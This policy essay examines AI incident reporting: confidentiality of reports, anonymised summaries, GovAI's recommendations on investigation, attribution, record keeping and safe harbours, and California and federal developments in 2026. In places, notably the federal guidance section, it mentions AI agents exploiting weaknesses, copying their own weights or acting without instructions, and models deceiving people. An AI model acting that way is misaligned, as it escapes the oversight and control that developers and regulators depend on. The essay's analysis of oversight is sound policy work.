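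The task force does not appear to have published a finished reporting process by then. Companies had instructions to report incidents immediately, but no public rules on which ones qualified, what to include or how officials would protect the information.

### Keeping reports confidential

The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests mainly to keep companies candid. California's exemption also covers whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risk. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the reporting rules.

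An exemption from disclosure keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports, but hackers could still steal them. A good theft report describes how an intruder reached the weights and may identify a weakness the company hasn't yet fixed. A collection of such reports from every large developer would be very useful to anyone planning another theft.

This nearly happened in another industry in January 2024, when hackers got into a system at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that anything had been copied, but it warned the companies that the hackers might have done so. A state emergency office is certainly vulnerable to the same kind of break-in.

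California's statute requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports about internal use of models to staff with a specific need to know. It does not expressly apply this rule to other incident reports, such as one about the theft of a model already on sale, but the office could apply the same limit to all reports.

Collecting less information is a better protection. The first notice needs enough detail for somebody to act, but the technical account of the weakness could stay with the developer, where officials could inspect it. IAPS also recommends that governments pay for the technical capacity to protect and analyse what they receive. Without that capacity, a state would be asking companies to move sensitive information from a secure system to a less secure one.

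### Publishing what others can learn

Keeping reports completely secret would waste much of the information in them. Wei and Heim list uses for incident reports well beyond the agency that receives them, such as testing whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate risks. Other developers need to know how a thief got in, and legislators need to know whether the law is producing any reports.

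California's anonymised annual summary of incident reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity is difficult in such a small industry. If a summary said that the weights of one developer's new model had been stolen, readers would suspect only a handful of companies, and a few days of unexplained downtime at one of them might reveal which it was. So an official who took the restrictions seriously might publish little more than the number of incidents.

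The solution is to give different readers different information. A technical warning can go to every frontier developer within days, describing the intruder's method without naming the victim. A later public summary can cover how many reports of each kind arrived, how quickly companies sent them and what officials did in response. This summary would show whether the system worked, and it wouldn't help a thief.

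### GovAI's proposals for what happens next

Under California's law, a report can be the end of the matter. The office has to review it, but the reporting rules don't require anyone to investigate the incident or fix its cause. GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations in September 2026 that mostly address this problem. The first two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and the main objection to them is the number of reports they would produce. The other five would:

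- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to attribute an AI agent's actions to whoever runs it;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours for candid, early reports;
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

#### Independent investigation

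GovAI points out that the investigations of recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. The EU does not require an outside investigation either. A company can choose which questions to ask in its own investigation and how much access to give any outsider it invites.

Qualified investigators are hard to find, because few people understand frontier models well enough and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026 may soon partly solve this problem in California. One creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and the other sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems for safety. These auditors and organisations could presumably investigate incidents as well.

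An independent investigation of a theft could also interfere with the police investigation already under way, by disturbing evidence or alerting the suspect. Each extra person who reads the access logs is someone else a foreign intelligence service might bribe. The independent investigation should probably wait until the police agree to it, and should concentrate on why the defences failed. Loss-of-control cases usually have no suspect to alert, so there is less reason to wait.

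#### Attribution

The attribution proposal addresses cases like the German wiki, where the agents' account names helped identify OpenAI. Victims can't rely on such lucky clues, but if agents carried a reliable identifier, a company under attack could quickly find out whom to call.

An identifier would do much less against deliberate misuse or theft. A criminal would try to remove it or forge someone else's, and a thief running a stolen copy could do either freely. Some researchers are trying to build marks into the weights, which might at least help a developer recognise its own model on a seized computer.

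#### Preserving records

The EU code requires its signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. California's reporting rules don't specify which records a developer must keep. A company could delete its access logs after 90 days without breaking those rules, then discover a theft on day 120, after the evidence is gone.

Privacy is the strongest objection to a broad preservation rule. Requiring developers to store every conversation in case one later mattered would end zero-data-retention services and create an enormous collection of confidential data that could be stolen.

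But the objection applies mainly to misuse, because logs of access to the weights contain no customer conversations and take up comparatively little space. A law could require developers to keep these logs for years, and to preserve a customer's conversations only once the developer reasonably suspected a serious incident.

#### Safe harbour

GovAI suggests testing safe harbours before adopting them widely, which seems wise because their effects are uncertain. A company may report sooner if it knows the report can't be used against it in a lawsuit. It may also become less careful if reporting promptly protects it from the consequences of bad security. People injured by a stolen model would reasonably ask why they couldn't use the company's admission in court.

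A narrow form of protection would address much of this concern. The government would promise not to use the report itself as evidence, but courts could still see the underlying logs and emails. Congress wrote a similar rule into CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber incident law. The protection for AI developers could also depend on reporting truthfully and by the deadline, so a company that hid a theft for three months would not be protected.

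The White House may be trying something similar. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. This account comes from a software vendor's news page and contains inconsistent dates, so the details are uncertain.

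Even if it is accurate, the offer has a large gap, because advice to federal agencies doesn't bind a state attorney general or an injured person's lawyer, and California was about to sue OpenAI. A developer deciding whether to send a candid report would still have to assume that somebody might use it in court. Only legislation could give developers much more certainty.

#### Requiring fixes

The last recommendation would require someone to check that the developer had fixed the problem. A developer can't undo a theft, but it can close the route the thief used, limit how fast data leaves its machines and reduce the number of people who can access the weights.

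Officials may not know enough to judge whether a plan is adequate, and a formal approval could give everyone false confidence. An outside auditor could test the repair by attempting the same break-in. Timing matters when sharing the lesson with other developers, because they should hear about a flaw in common software before criminals do.

### What had happened by December 2026

No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report in California during the law's first eleven months. The office may have received some anyway, because reports are exempt from disclosure. For example, a developer could have confidentially reported a model's deception, which is reportable even if no one is injured. But the office has probably received very few reports, because the law defines incidents narrowly and the state's view is that the Hugging Face breach fell outside that definition.

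The first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. If it records no incidents, readers could easily conclude that nothing dangerous happened in 2026. They would learn more if the office also stated how many reports it received from the public and how many it rejected for not meeting the definition.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Someone has to decide which reports need a phone call that night, which can wait, and which belong to another agency. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two of the writers have since moved to organisations with a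 direct interest in the outcome, one to the Office of Emergency Services and the other to Anthropic.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including an emergency "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and told agencies to speed up work on the two new laws about auditors and safety assessments.

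The recommendations released on 18 November include wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not specify which additional incidents developers would have to report, or whether a model theft would still have to cause an injury to be reportable.

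A shutdown power would be useful against a model on the developer's own servers but not against a stolen copy, so the reporting recommendation matters more for theft. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that Newsom presented the package as a blueprint for state legislation. But his term ends in January 2027, and his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to it.

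The most detailed federal guidance so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from October 2026. It covers the whole course of an incident, from limiting what agents can reach to notifying affected parties, the government and the public. It advises developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and to pay particular attention to any channel through which agents could copy model weights. According to Hoefer, it also calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the agents resume work.

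The practices also define near misses as events that did not become control incidents but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. This category is much broader than anything the state laws require developers to report.

However, the practices cover agents that act without instructions during training and testing, not people who steal or misuse models. If California accepted this document in place of its own rules, it would gain a wider definition of loss of control but lose most of its coverage of misuse and theft. The document therefore seems a poor candidate for the state's federal alternative, at least by itself.

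*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, announces a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people from government, industry and universities considered attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse as well as unintended actions. Its list of future work includes collecting evidence, sharing information, and dividing responsibilities among the companies that develop models, the businesses that deploy them and the people who use them.
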